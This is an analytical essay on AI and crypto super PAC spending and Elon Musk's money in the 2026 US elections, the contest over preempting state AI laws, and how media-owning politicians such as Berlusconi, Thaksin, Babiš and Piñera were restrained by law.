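Opponents of the industry were advertising too. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about technology companies' power in 136 federal and governors' races, with spending of perhaps $60 million. It found only two such ads by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and counted broadly, including ads that linked Republicans to billionaire donors. Even so, its total suggests that the AI networks did not dominate what voters heard about the industry.

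On election day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These votes are good evidence that people dislike having data centers nearby, which is a warning to any candidate who accepts the industry's help. They are weaker evidence of what voters think about AI law, because someone can vote against a data center over its water use or its effect on electricity bills and have no opinion on whether Congress should override California's safety rules.

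### Why win rates mislead

After the election, a Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the group's network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

A donor with no influence could match Fairshake's record of 84 wins out of 92, or 91 percent. If a donor backed 74 candidates who were certain to win and 18 who each had an even chance, on average 83 of the 92 (74 + 9) would win, or 90 percent.

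The AI networks' early records have the same weakness, because many of the candidates they supported were likely to win anyway. CNBC reported in July that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries. Two were still awaiting theirs, and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost. Public First's candidates had won every race except Bores's.

White's *Election results* compares crypto and AI spending on primaries for 88 seats with the outcomes. The donors got what they wanted in 80 seats, or 91 percent, but only 72 percent of their $133.8 million supported the winning side, so on average they spent more per seat where they lost.

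A low win rate in close races can also mislead. By the morning after the election, the side that crypto and AI super PACs supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called. In most of those races, a Democrat beat a Republican in a strong year for Democrats. In 2024, the same money might have backed seven winners without changing any more votes.

Twelve races are also too few to reveal a realistic effect. Suppose the result in a competitive race typically differs from the forecast by 5 points for reasons unrelated to the super PACs. The average over twelve races would then typically be off by 5 / √12, or about 1.4 points. An advertising effect would have to be nearly 3 points to stand out from chance, which is larger than most measured effects of slanted news outlets. The results therefore rule out that AI money can reliably choose winners in close races, but they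 don't rule out that it moved some votes.

### Where campaign money matters most

Candidates who raise more money usually win, partly because donors prefer likely winners. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt reduced this problem by studying House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Their personal qualities stayed much the same between contests, so he could better isolate the effect of spending. An extra $100,000, in 1990 dollars, added only about a third of a percentage point to a candidate's vote share.

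Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact early in the year changed some minds, but the change faded before election day. Campaigns did persuade people when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had identified the voters who would care.

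Party labels help explain this. Most people vote for their usual party in a general election, and ads rarely change their minds. Primary voters choose among candidates of the same party, often knowing almost nothing about them, and many people have no settled view on a ballot measure. Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion can work in primaries and ballot measure campaigns.

Most of their experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, while super PACs mainly buy television and online advertising. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), by John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw, found that television ads move votes, and move many more in races for lower offices than for president. Money should therefore affect results most in primaries and state legislative races, less in general elections for the House or Senate, and least in presidential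 elections.

By this standard, the AI networks chose sensibly when they put $50.7 million into primaries, though primaries were still risky. Matt Brown's *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (2026) reported that the two industries mostly lost there in March. Over the whole season, crypto super PACs put $48.5 million into competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it (64 percent) backed winners. That is better than Fairshake's record in November, when it lost three of its four competitive races. The difference is consistent with the research, but a Democratic wave would also produce it, because a wave hurts Republicans in November and has no effect on a contest between two Democrats.

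California's legislature may be the best place to look for an effect. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that at least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats there. Few voters follow these races, and California's rules can put two Democrats on the November ballot, so party labels don't always help people choose. The winners may already have been favorites, so a test would need to compare them with similar candidates who got no technology money.

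These nine members could matter more to AI companies than a senator would. California has passed binding rules for the largest AI developers, and a few votes in its legislature can change a law that companies follow nationwide.

### Musk's three elections

| Election | Musk's spending | Main purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $291m | Trump and other Republicans | Republicans won the presidency and both chambers |
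| Wisconsin Supreme Court, April 2025 | Over $20m, with allied groups | Brad Schimel, the conservative candidate | Schimel lost by about 10 points |
| 2026 midterms | $486m | Republicans in Congress, and candidates in Texas | Democrats won both chambers and the top races in Texas |

The three elections differed in much more than Musk's spending, so his apparent steady loss of influence may have other explanations. Voters were unhappy with a Democratic administration in 2024 and with a Republican one in 2026. In Wisconsin, he drew attacks by handing two voters $1 million checks at a rally, and Democrats campaigned against him as much as against Schimel.

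*What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence* (Cameron, 2026) traced the roughly $445 million Musk had spent by mid-October. His America PAC had received $216 million for field operations and turnout, and the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican Senate candidates, had received $168 million. More than $200 million went to races in Texas. Musk also posted constantly for Republicans on X, once telling followers that the "fate of Texas and America is at stake" in the Senate race.

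Texas cast about 8.1 million votes for governor in 2022. If turnout in 2026 was similar, Musk spent about $25 per vote there. Governor Greg Abbott still lost, and Ken Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988, according to *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026).

Getting supporters to vote is a better use of money in a general election than trying to convert opponents. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, Alan Gerber and Donald Green found that home visits raised turnout substantially, letters raised it slightly, and phone calls had no effect. In 2024, when America PAC did much of Trump's canvassing in the closest states, a turnout increase of a point or so could have mattered. In Texas in 2026, even a well-run field campaign could not close the gap. Nobody has measured the effect of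 either operation by comparing the voters it visited with similar voters it did not visit.

No one has separated the effect of Musk's money from that of his posts. He used both in the same races at the same time, and his followers on X are not a random sample of voters. The 2026 results suggest a limit on what the two can do together. An owner with the country's largest campaign budget and a major social network could not prevent his party's defeat in a bad year, even in a state Trump had carried by double digits.

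Musk's money may give him power inside the Republican Party even when its candidates lose. An expert on political spending quoted in Rogelberg (2026), *'He basically gets to steer a political party'*, said the spending was also about "setting the agenda". A party that relies on one man for its turnout operation has reason to avoid offending him. Evidence of this power would be Republicans changing position after he threatened to withhold money. Agreement alone would not be enough, because Musk gives to people who already agree with him on most things.

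Elon Musk has not consistently used his political leverage to seek lighter AI rules. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California safety bill stricter than the one Governor Newsom later signed, while Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed it. We can infer little from his campaign spending about what AI law he wants.

### The contest over state AI laws

The AI networks' clearest shared interest is federal preemption, in which a law of Congress overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow them down and help China, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Critics reply that Congress has passed almost nothing on AI, so overriding the states would leave few binding rules.

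Preemption has been in dispute since before the AI super PACs existed:

- **May 2025.** The House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.
- **July 2025.** The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Later that month, the White House published an AI plan that opposed sending federal AI funds to states with burdensome AI rules.
- **August 2025.** Leading the Future began work.
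- **December 2025.** After another attempt in Congress failed, Trump ordered his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold funds from them, as Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as* (2026) described.
- **July 2026.** Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing".

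An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Courts have to decide whether the state has violated the Constitution or an existing federal law, and until they do, companies still have to comply. But the threat of lawsuits and lost funds in the order can make states hesitate.

The networks' positions on preemption overlap. Leading the Future wants a national framework but says it does not oppose all state laws, and it supports the final version of RAISE. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The networks therefore differ mainly on how strong a federal law must be before it replaces state rules.

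On September 29, 2026, five weeks before the election, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Trump, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31.

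The accord could give the public more information about AI companies, but a company that ignores a voluntary commitment has not necessarily broken any law. Three of the six companies belong to the owners of YouTube, Facebook and X. The six include companies on both sides of the super PAC fight, so the accord isn't evidence that one network's money beat the other's.

The election has not yet changed who votes on AI law, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. In July, CNBC wrote that the outgoing Congress was unlikely to finish an AI bill in the few days it had left. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs in both chambers, which lets them hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without Trump's agreement. Passing a law will be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. A bill that only overrode state AI laws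 would probably fail, and so would a strict safety law that Republicans opposed.

A stalemate would give each side part of what it wants. State laws would survive, which is what Public First wanted if there was no strong federal law. AI companies would face no new federal obligations beyond their voluntary ones.

### What influence the money bought

Super PACs probably didn't create the push for preemption. The House had voted for a ban on state AI laws three months before Leading the Future began, and Trump's administration had declared its opposition to burdensome state rules one month before it began. His December order went further in the same direction. Trump would probably have opposed state AI laws even without the super PACs.

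AI companies' gifts to Trump's 2025 inauguration may have mattered more than the super PACs' money. Campaign Legal Center argues that the gifts brought "returns" in policy. Unlike the super PACs' money, the gifts came before the policies, but Trump had already promised during his campaign to cut AI regulation. Companies may have given to support a decision he had made, or to stay on good terms with him whatever he decided.

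New York's RAISE Act is a better example of a law that changed in the industry's favor. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she pressed legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and cut its penalties. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Leading the Future, which had already made Bores its target, then supported the law. An industry threat may explain these changes, but Hochul also wanted the law to resemble California's, and companies had been lobbying her directly.

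Lobbying may matter more than election spending. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to Issue One, a reform group cited by NPR. At that rate, they would spend over $100 million in two years, more than all the AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Anthropic's lobbying spending more than quadrupled in the first quarter of 2026, to $1.56 million.

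Political scientists have good evidence that donations buy access. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its members. The attendees were all donors, but the group told only some randomly chosen offices this. Those offices made a senior official available three to four times as often as the other offices did. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

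The evidence that contributions change legislators' votes is weaker. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, reviewed about 40 studies and found that contributions had no clear effect in three out of four tests. Those studies predate super PACs and mostly measured recorded votes. A donor may have more influence over a sentence in a bill, or over a bill that never reaches a vote, than over a vote that constituents and reporters can see.

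The next Congress will allow a better test of whether the money changed members' positions. Researchers could compare members who received AI super PAC help with similar members of the same party who did not, looking at amendments and committee votes as well as final votes. Because donors choose candidates who already agree with them, the comparison should include only members who had taken a position on state AI laws before the money arrived. If those who received help moved further toward preempting state laws than the others, the money probably had something to do with it. If both groups moved equally, the donors had mostly supported members for views they already held.

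## Media owners who won office, and the laws written to restrain them

An owner can also run for office himself instead of funding other people's campaigns. Media owners have led the governments of Italy, Thailand, the Czech Republic and Chile, though none of the AI company owners described so far has won an election. Legislators in those four countries and the EU have tried to stop media owners from using their companies to win elections and from favoring those companies once in office.

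### How often billionaires seek office

Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts found in *Billionaire Politicians* that 242 of the 2,072 people on *Forbes*' 2017 list, or 11.7 percent, had held or sought public office by the end of 2020. They did not count 37 others who had been in politics before they became rich.

About 29 percent of billionaires in autocracies had entered politics, compared with 5 percent in democracies. China accounts for much of the gap, because 116 of its 319 billionaires had done so, nearly all as members of assemblies that approve what the Communist Party has already decided. Without China, the worldwide rate was 7.2 percent. The rate in the United States was 3.7 percent, or 21 of 569, and none of the 33 billionaires in Japan or the 32 in Australia had sought office.

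Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that rich people in autocracies take office to protect their fortunes, which a ruler could confiscate. In a democracy, billionaires can usually get what they want through donations, media ownership and personal contacts, without campaigning or disclosing their finances. If so, the low rate of office-holding among American billionaires doesn't mean that they lack influence.

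The study cites American research on lawyers, businesspeople, educators and activists to show that the overall rate is high. Fewer than 4 percent of those who had thought about running for office did so. American billionaires ran or served at about the same rate, 3.7 percent, but that figure covers everyone on the list, including people who never considered running.

Billionaires won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered, or 80 percent. This rate overstates how much money helps a candidate win, since rich candidates can wait for a race they are likely to win, and the study counts each re-election as another victory. The study's 2017 list of billionaires also leaves out people who had already lost their fortunes because of their politics. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, once the richest man in Russia, had dropped off the list after he fell out with Vladimir Putin and spent ten years in prison.

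About 12 percent of the billionaires had a stake in a media company. Krcmaric and colleagues do not compare their political success with that of the others, so the best evidence on media owners in office comes from individual careers.

### Silvio Berlusconi

Berlusconi's television business depended on politicians long before he entered politics. Italian law reserved national broadcasting for the state, so in the early 1980s he had his local stations show the same programs at the same time. In October 1984, judges in three cities cut off the broadcasts. Within days, the Socialist prime minister Bettino Craxi, a friend of Berlusconi's, issued a decree to restore them. A 1990 law then let Berlusconi keep all three of his national channels.

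Corruption investigations destroyed Craxi's party and its allies between 1992 and 1994. Hopkin and Ignazi, in *Newly Governing Parties In Italy*, treat Italy as an extreme case of a wider change in the 1990s, when new parties entered governments across Western Europe. Berlusconi announced his candidacy in January 1994 in a recorded message sent to television stations, and his party, Forza Italia, won the March election with its allies. Staff from Publitalia, the company that sold advertising on his channels, had helped choose and train the party's candidates.

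His first government lasted seven months, but he returned to power in 2001. In April 2002, on a visit to Bulgaria, he accused two journalists and a comedian of making "criminal use" of public television. None of them had a program on public television by the end of the year.

Silvio Berlusconi's government protected his television channels. The Constitutional Court had ruled that one of them, Rete 4, had to stop terrestrial broadcasting by the end of 2003 because its owner held too many frequencies, but a government decree kept it on the air. In 2004 a new law limited each owner to 20 percent of the media market but defined that market so broadly, including books and films, that Berlusconi's group was under the limit. A rival company, Europa 7, had won a national license in 1999 and waited almost ten years for frequencies to broadcast on. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights awarded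 it €10 million.

Holding office also brought Berlusconi advertising revenue. In *Market-Based Lobbying* (2016), DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues found that companies, especially those in heavily regulated industries, moved advertising to his channels while he was prime minister. They estimated the extra revenue at about €1 billion between 1994 and 2009. A company could legally seek the government's goodwill by buying commercials from the prime minister's family business, without being asked to.

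Coalition partners, voters, financial markets and judges each helped end Silvio Berlusconi's time in power. The Northern League brought down his first government, and he lost the elections of 1996 and 2006. He resigned in November 2011, when Italy's borrowing costs were soaring and he had lost his majority. In 2013 Italy's highest court upheld his conviction for tax fraud in his television business, and the Senate expelled him. He won back a Senate seat before he died in 2023.

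### The business-firm party

In *The Business Firm Model of Party Organisation* (1999), Jonathan Hopkin and Caterina Paolucci described Forza Italia as a "business firm" party. Older parties usually grew out of a movement, such as the trade unions or the Catholic Church, and their leaders had to satisfy a large membership. A business-firm party begins with a founder who wants office. He pays for polling, advertising and staff instead of relying on members, and he can change the party's policies whenever polls suggest that others would be more popular.

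A party like Silvio Berlusconi's Forza Italia has no real contest for its nomination because its founder controls the people who would decide it. *Forza Italia a livello locale un marchio in franchising* explains that the national leadership chose regional officials, who chose those below them, so most local leaders owed their positions to the top. A rival would have needed the support of Berlusconi's appointees and another source of money.

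Voters can still reject the founder at a general election, and the party may not survive the defeat. Hopkin and Paolucci's other example is Spain's Union of the Democratic Centre, which Adolfo Suárez led to victory in 1977. Suárez was neither rich nor a media owner, but his party also had few loyal members. It fell from 168 seats to about a dozen in 1982.

Forza Italia owed its founder, Berlusconi, about €90 million when he died, and the party now owes that money to his children. They hold no office in the party, which is part of Italy's governing coalition, but its leaders have a clear reason to listen to them.

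### Thaksin Shinawatra

Thaksin made his money from government concessions. His company, Shin Corporation, ran Thailand's largest mobile phone network and its communications satellites. He founded the party Thai Rak Thai ("Thais Love Thais") in 1998, paid many of its costs and recruited sitting members of parliament from other parties. In 2000 Shin bought control of iTV, a channel set up after state channels hid the army's killing of protesters in 1992.

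Thaksin won the January 2001 election. Within weeks, iTV dismissed more than 20 journalists who had complained that its owners were interfering in election coverage. Newspapers that criticized the government lost advertising from state agencies and Shin companies. Shin also sued a media campaigner, Supinya Klangnarong, for 400 million baht (about $10 million) after she said the company had profited from Thaksin's government. A court cleared her of criminal libel in 2006, and Shin dropped its lawsuit.

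Kalyanpur's *The Price of Power* counts 13 of Thailand's 100 richest people in Thaksin Shinawatra's administration. *Big Business Owners in Politics* (2009), by Pramuan Bunkanwanicha and Yupana Wiwattanakantang, found that the market value of such owners' companies rose sharply once the owners took office. The companies also gained market share, helped by regulations that held back Thai and foreign competitors. This is some of the best evidence that political power is profitable, because the gains followed the owners' entry into government.

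Thaksin's downfall began in January 2006, when his family sold its stake in Shin to Temasek, Singapore's state investment fund, for about $1.9 billion and paid no tax on the profit. Large protests followed, and the army overthrew him in September. In 2010 the Supreme Court confiscated 46 billion baht, about $1.4 billion, after finding that he had secretly kept his Shin shares in relatives' names while he was prime minister.

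Parties loyal to Thaksin won again in 2007 and 2011, and his sister and daughter both became prime minister. He returned from exile in 2023 and later went to prison. Xinhua's *Former Thai PM Thaksin set free after royal pardon* (2026) reported that he was free by June 9, after a pardon ended his probation early. According to Saksornchai's *Former Thai PM freed early from parole after receiving royal pardon* (2026), the family's party, Pheu Thai, belongs to the governing coalition, but relatives say he may step back from politics. South China Morning Post's *Thailand's Thaksin officially free but faces new multimillion tax battle* (2026) reported that officials are still pursuing him for tax.

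### Andrej Babiš

Babiš owned Agrofert, a Czech group of fertilizer, farming and food companies that collects European Union farm subsidies. He founded ANO as a protest movement in 2011 and paid for it himself. In June 2013 Agrofert bought MAFRA, the publisher of two of the country's leading newspapers, *Mladá fronta Dnes* and *Lidové noviny*. ANO came second in the parliamentary election that October, and Babiš became finance minister. ANO was as much a business-firm party as Forza Italia. At its 2015 congress Babiš ran unopposed for leader and won every vote.

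In May 2017 someone posted recordings online in which Babiš and a *Mladá fronta Dnes* reporter discussed when to publish damaging material about his political rivals. Babiš said he had been set up. The prime minister removed him from the finance ministry, but ANO easily won that year's election and Babiš became prime minister. No comparable evidence has emerged about an owner's role at CBS or the *Washington Post*.

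Babiš left office after ANO narrowly lost the 2021 election, and in January 2023 he lost the presidential election to Petr Pavel, a retired general. He sold the newspapers later that year, while parliament was debating a stricter ban on politicians owning media. ANO won the October 2025 election, and he became prime minister again on December 9.

### Sebastián Piñera

Piñera, an investor who helped bring credit cards to Chile, sat in the Senate in the 1990s and then led National Renewal, an established conservative party that competed for votes with another party on the right. In 2005 he bought Chilevisión, a national television channel. He lost the presidential runoff in January 2006 and won the next one four years later.

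Chilean law did not require Sebastián Piñera to sell any of his holdings. He put his financial investments into blind trusts during the campaign and sold his large stake in the airline LAN around the time of his inauguration in March 2010. Critics complained that he had waited until his victory raised the share price. In August, five months into his presidency, he agreed to sell his television channel, Chilevisión, for about $150 million to Time Warner, which owned CNN at the time.

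Chile's constitution barred Sebastián Piñera from serving consecutive terms, so he left office in 2014. He no longer owned a television channel when he won his coalition's primary and then the presidency in 2017. In 2021, leaked financial documents showed that his family had sold its stake in a mining project during his first year as president, and that the buyer had agreed to make the last payment only if the state did not protect the surrounding area. Piñera said he had not known of the sale at the time, and the Senate rejected an attempt to remove him. Selling the channel had removed one conflict of interest, but he had others because of his many investments. A 2016 law requires presidents and other senior officials with large investments to hand over management of those investments.

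### Elections won and lost

| Owner | Won while owning media | Lost while owning media | Won without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlusconi | 1994, 2001, 2008 | 1996, 2006, 2013 | Never sold his channels |
| Thaksin | 2001, 2005 | None | 2007 and 2011, through allied parties |
| Babiš | 2017 | 2021; 2023 (president) | 2025 |
| Piñera | 2010 | 2006 | 2017 |

The table leaves out ANO's second place in 2013. While the four men owned media outlets, they won seven national elections and lost six. Three of them, or their allies, also won after they no longer had the outlets. The outlets may still have helped, since an owner might have lost by more without them, and the studies of Italian television found an effect on votes. Perhaps a channel helps most when its owner is new to politics, and by 2025 Czech voters already knew who Babiš was.

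Men who became prime minister or president are also a biased sample. Krcmaric and colleagues identify eight billionaires who sought office and never held any, and two of those owned media companies:

- **Hary Tanoesoedibjo, Indonesia.** He owns four national television channels. He founded a party called Perindo in 2015, and his channels played its anthem constantly. It won 2.7 percent of the vote in 2019 and 1.3 percent in 2024, short of the 4 percent it needed to enter parliament. But it had backed the winning president in 2019, who made Tanoesoedibjo's daughter a deputy minister.
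- **Mikhail Prokhorov, Russia.** He controlled the business news company RBC and won almost 8 percent in the 2012 presidential election. In 2016, after RBC had investigated people close to Putin, the authorities searched his companies' offices and RBC's top editors left. He sold it the next year.

Cem Uzan, a Turkish tycoon, is missing from the study because he was no longer on the list. His family owned the Star television channel and newspaper, a mobile phone network and banks. He founded the Youth Party in 2002 and drew crowds with free concerts and food, but it won only 7 percent of the vote, below the 10 percent needed to enter parliament. Over the next two years, the government took over the family's main bank and more than 200 of the family's companies, including Star. Politics was not the only reason, since regulators had found billions of dollars missing from the bank, but Uzan had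 lost the election and had no allies in government to protect him.

### Italy's laws of 2000 and 2004

Italy's center-left majority passed an equal-airtime law, known as *par condicio*, in February 2000, while Berlusconi was in opposition. During a campaign, national broadcasters may not sell political advertising, and they must give the parties free time on equal terms and treat them evenly in news programs. The communications regulator, AGCOM, monitors broadcasts and can fine a station or order it to compensate a neglected party.

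The law punished violations only after they had aired. On May 20, 2011, between the two rounds of local elections, five news programs on public television and on Berlusconi's channels ran interviews with him on the same evening. AGCOM fined the broadcasters about €816,000 in total within days, but his company's share was trivial for a group its size. His candidates still lost Milan and Naples. The law regulates airtime better than tone, and it is strictest in the last weeks of a campaign. It could do nothing about years of entertainment programs that had made some viewers more receptive to him.

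Berlusconi's own government introduced the conflict-of-interest law of July 2004. It barred ministers from running companies but let them keep owning them, which suited Berlusconi because his children and longtime associates already ran his companies. To prove a conflict, the authorities had to show both that a decision had particularly benefited the minister's business and that it had harmed the public interest. The broadcasting law that protected Rete 4 could avoid a finding of conflict if its supporters argued that more channels were good for viewers. In 2005 the Venice Commission, a group of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, doubted that the conflict-of-interest law would have much effect on Berlusconi's situation.

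### The Czech law of 2017 and the trusts

In 2017 the Czech parliament amended its conflict-of-interest law, and the changes were so openly aimed at Andrej Babiš that they became known as "Lex Babiš". They bar companies in which a minister owns at least 25 percent from receiving public contracts or discretionary subsidies, and bar politicians from controlling a broadcaster or newspaper. Babiš called the law unconstitutional, but the Constitutional Court upheld it in 2020.

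Days before the law took effect, Babiš moved Agrofert, including its newspapers, into two trusts. In a trust, the founder hands over the assets, a trustee manages them, a protector may supervise the trustee, and beneficiaries receive the income. Whether the founder has given up control depends on who fills these roles and who can replace them. Babiš's wife helped oversee the trusts, and he could get the assets back when he left politics. European Commission auditors concluded that he still controlled Agrofert.

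Even an independent trustee solves only part of the problem. A trust is "blind" when the founder doesn't know what it holds, which is possible if the trustee can sell his shares and buy others. A founder who puts a single company into a trust still knows which decisions will help it.

After returning to power, Babiš tried again to separate himself from Agrofert. In February 2026 he put his shares into a new structure, RSVP Trust, and said he would never own the company again. In April the Czech agency that pays farm subsidies resumed work on Agrofert's applications, relying on outside legal opinions. But the European Commission ordered its own legal assessment and found in September that the trust did not adequately resolve a potential conflict of interest, according to Domácí Politika's *Babišův svěřenský fond podle Komise střet zájmů neřeší* (2026). The Commission held back €3.18 million.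 European prosecutors have opened a case over the subsidies, but it is at an early stage.

The Commission also asked the Czech authorities not to claim European money for any project since December 9, 2025, that involved companies Babiš controls or is connected to, according to Agris.cz's *EK kvůli Babišovi pozastavila část dotací Agrofertu* (2026). It exempted direct payments to farmers because it thought a minister's conflict of interest was unlikely to affect them. In October it repeated its finding in a letter to the anti-corruption group Transparency International, as Novinky's *Babiš je ve střetu zájmů, potvrdila Evropská komise* (2026) reported. Babiš says that he gets no benefit from Agrofert and isn't interested in the Commission's opinion.

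On December 1 the Commission released the €3.18 million after Czech officials showed that the money was for projects approved before Babiš became prime minister, or under rules set before then (Zachová 2026, *Komise odblokovala dotace pro Agrofert. Babišův střet zájmů dál řeší*). The Commission has not changed its view of the trust and may withhold money again.

In 2026 the European Commission was the main check on Babiš. It provides much of the money for the payments and does not answer to him, whereas the Czech agency that approved them is part of the government he leads. The United States has no outside body that could similarly withhold federal contracts from a president's company.

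### Thailand's ban on candidates with media shares

After the 2006 coup, Thailand's new constitution barred politicians in office from owning media companies. The 2017 constitution, written under a military government, barred anyone who owns shares in a newspaper or "any mass media business" from running for parliament. Thailand's Constitutional Court said in *Ruling No. 14/2562* (2019) that the rule was meant to stop owners from using their outlets for political gain and undermining the media's impartiality. Thaksin had used iTV this way. But the rule has no minimum shareholding, so it also bars shareholders who have no power over any newsroom.

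Thailand's ban on media shareholders running for parliament first disqualified a different billionaire, Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit, heir to a car parts company. He founded the Future Forward party in 2018 to oppose the army's role in politics, and it came third in the March 2019 election. He had held 675,000 shares in V-Luck Media, which Asia Times described as a defunct publisher of glossy magazines for airlines. He said he had sold them to his mother on January 8, a month before the party registered its candidates.

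The court removed him from parliament by seven votes to two, according to Bangkok Post's *Thanathorn disqualified as MP*. Two questions decided the case:

- **Was V-Luck still a media company?** It had stopped producing magazines and dismissed its staff in November 2018. The judges held that it still counted because its owners had not dissolved it or cancelled its registration as a publisher, so it could resume business at any time.
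- **Had he really sold the shares?** The company did not report a change of shareholders until March 21, although it had normally done so promptly. His mother's check for 6.75 million baht went into the bank 128 days after its date, while earlier large checks had taken 45 days at most.

The doubts about the sale were reasonable. Nation Thailand's *Thanathorn, disputing verdict, says party will carry on* (2019) reported Thanathorn's reply that the court had relied on assumptions and had never shown that the rule against influencing public opinion applied to V-Luck. His second point is stronger, because a company with no staff and no magazine could not have helped him win votes.

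Three months later, the court dissolved Future Forward, a party that opposed the generals, because Thanathorn had lent it 191 million baht. To keep rich people from buying parties, Thai law caps donations to a party at 10 million baht a year per person, and the court treated the loan as a way around the cap.

The court treated government members more gently at first. It suspended Thanathorn in May 2019, six months before it ruled on his case. But Bangkok Post's *Court to probe 32 MPs' shares* reported that the court let 32 government members facing the same accusation keep working, saying their cases were different. Nation Thailand's *Court accused of govt bias as Move Forward MP suspended* (2020) reported that in October 2020 the court cleared 29 coalition members and unseated one opposition member, the filmmaker Thanwarin Sukkhapisit, which led to accusations of bias. The Constitutional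 Court of Thailand's *Constitutional Court Ruling No. 20/2563 (2020)* counted Thanwarin's two production companies as media because they could convey "meaningful materials" to the public. The ruling also cleared the other 28 members whose cases it decided.

Pita Limjaroenrat led Future Forward's successor, Move Forward, which won the most votes in the 2023 election after promising to reduce the army's power and break up business monopolies. He held 42,000 shares in iTV, about 0.0035 percent of the company, and said he had inherited them from his father. Although the government had taken iTV off the air in 2007, the shares put him at risk under a rule prompted partly by Thaksin's use of the channel.

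The court suspended Pita on July 19, 2023, the same day parliament refused to consider him a second time for prime minister. In January 2024 the court cleared him by eight votes to one. BenarNews' *Former Thai PM candidate Pita acquitted of violating election law* reported the court's reasoning that iTV had run no media business since losing its concession. That is hard to reconcile with Thanathorn's case, in which V-Luck still counted as a media company after it stopped publishing, although V-Luck had kept its registration and iTV had lost its license.

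By then, another party had formed a government. The shares were not the main reason Pita never became prime minister, since senators chosen under military rule had already voted against him, largely over his plan to soften the law against insulting the king. But a suspension can hurt a candidate as much as a conviction if the deciding vote takes place before the court rules.

### The European Media Freedom Act

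The European Union adopted its Media Freedom Act in 2024, and most of it has applied since August 2025. It regulates how owners and governments influence newspapers, but does not stop politicians from owning them.

News outlets must publish the names of owners who can influence them and how much state advertising they receive. Governments must distribute that advertising by public, objective criteria, which would have made it harder for Thaksin's government to punish critical newspapers. The rule does not cover advertising by private companies, so it would not have stopped Italian firms from moving their commercials to Berlusconi's channels.

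The act also requires every member state to assess how large media mergers affect pluralism and editorial independence, separately from their effect on competition. Nobody made that assessment when CBS and CNN came under one owner in the United States. The European rule also covers deals involving online platforms that give access to news, so it could apply to the purchase of a social network. It does not apply when an existing owner changes a network's feed.

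National authorities do most of the enforcement, and a board of European regulators can only issue opinions. This is a weakness where a media owner is also the prime minister. Hungary, whose government was then friendly with the owners of much of the country's press, challenged the act in the EU's top court in 2024.

### Whether AI owners would follow the same path

No AI owner controls as much of any large country's news as Berlusconi did while he was prime minister. But Berlusconi could not campaign on television in Germany, whereas Musk in effect campaigned there on X by interviewing an Alternative for Germany leader before the 2025 election. The party won 20.8 percent of the vote, roughly what polls had shown before he endorsed it. Thailand's ban and the Czech law apply only to candidates and officeholders, and Musk was neither in Germany. Laws on media mergers, advertising and platforms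 can apply to him there.

American owners have more often entered government by appointment than by election, as Musk did. Good Authority, where political scientists write about current events, noted after the 2024 election that Trump had picked several other very rich people for senior posts. An appointee does not need a party, but the president can dismiss him. Federal law bars executive branch employees from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, though the president and vice president are exempt. The White House said Musk would decide for himself when to step aside from such decisions.

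Billionaires who stay out of office can face less scrutiny. Krcmaric and colleagues describe a trade-off: a billionaire who runs may distort representation but has to state his positions, disclose his finances and face voters, while one who works behind the scenes does none of this. They cite Harlan Crow, a Texas billionaire who paid for Supreme Court Justice Clarence Thomas's luxury trips for decades before journalists found out in 2023. Owning X, CNN or the *Washington Post* is more visible than paying for a justice's travel, but voters can't remove the owners.

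The advertising evidence from Italy may be the most relevant to AI owners, because an owner may benefit from being close to power without holding office. In February 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Interpublic, an advertising group that needed federal approval for a merger, had felt pressure from X to get its clients to spend more there. Some people at Interpublic took this as a threat because Musk was close to Trump. Researchers could repeat the Italian study by checking whether heavily regulated companies increased their spending on X more than other companies did after the 2024 election, and whether they cut it when Musk and Trump quarreled.

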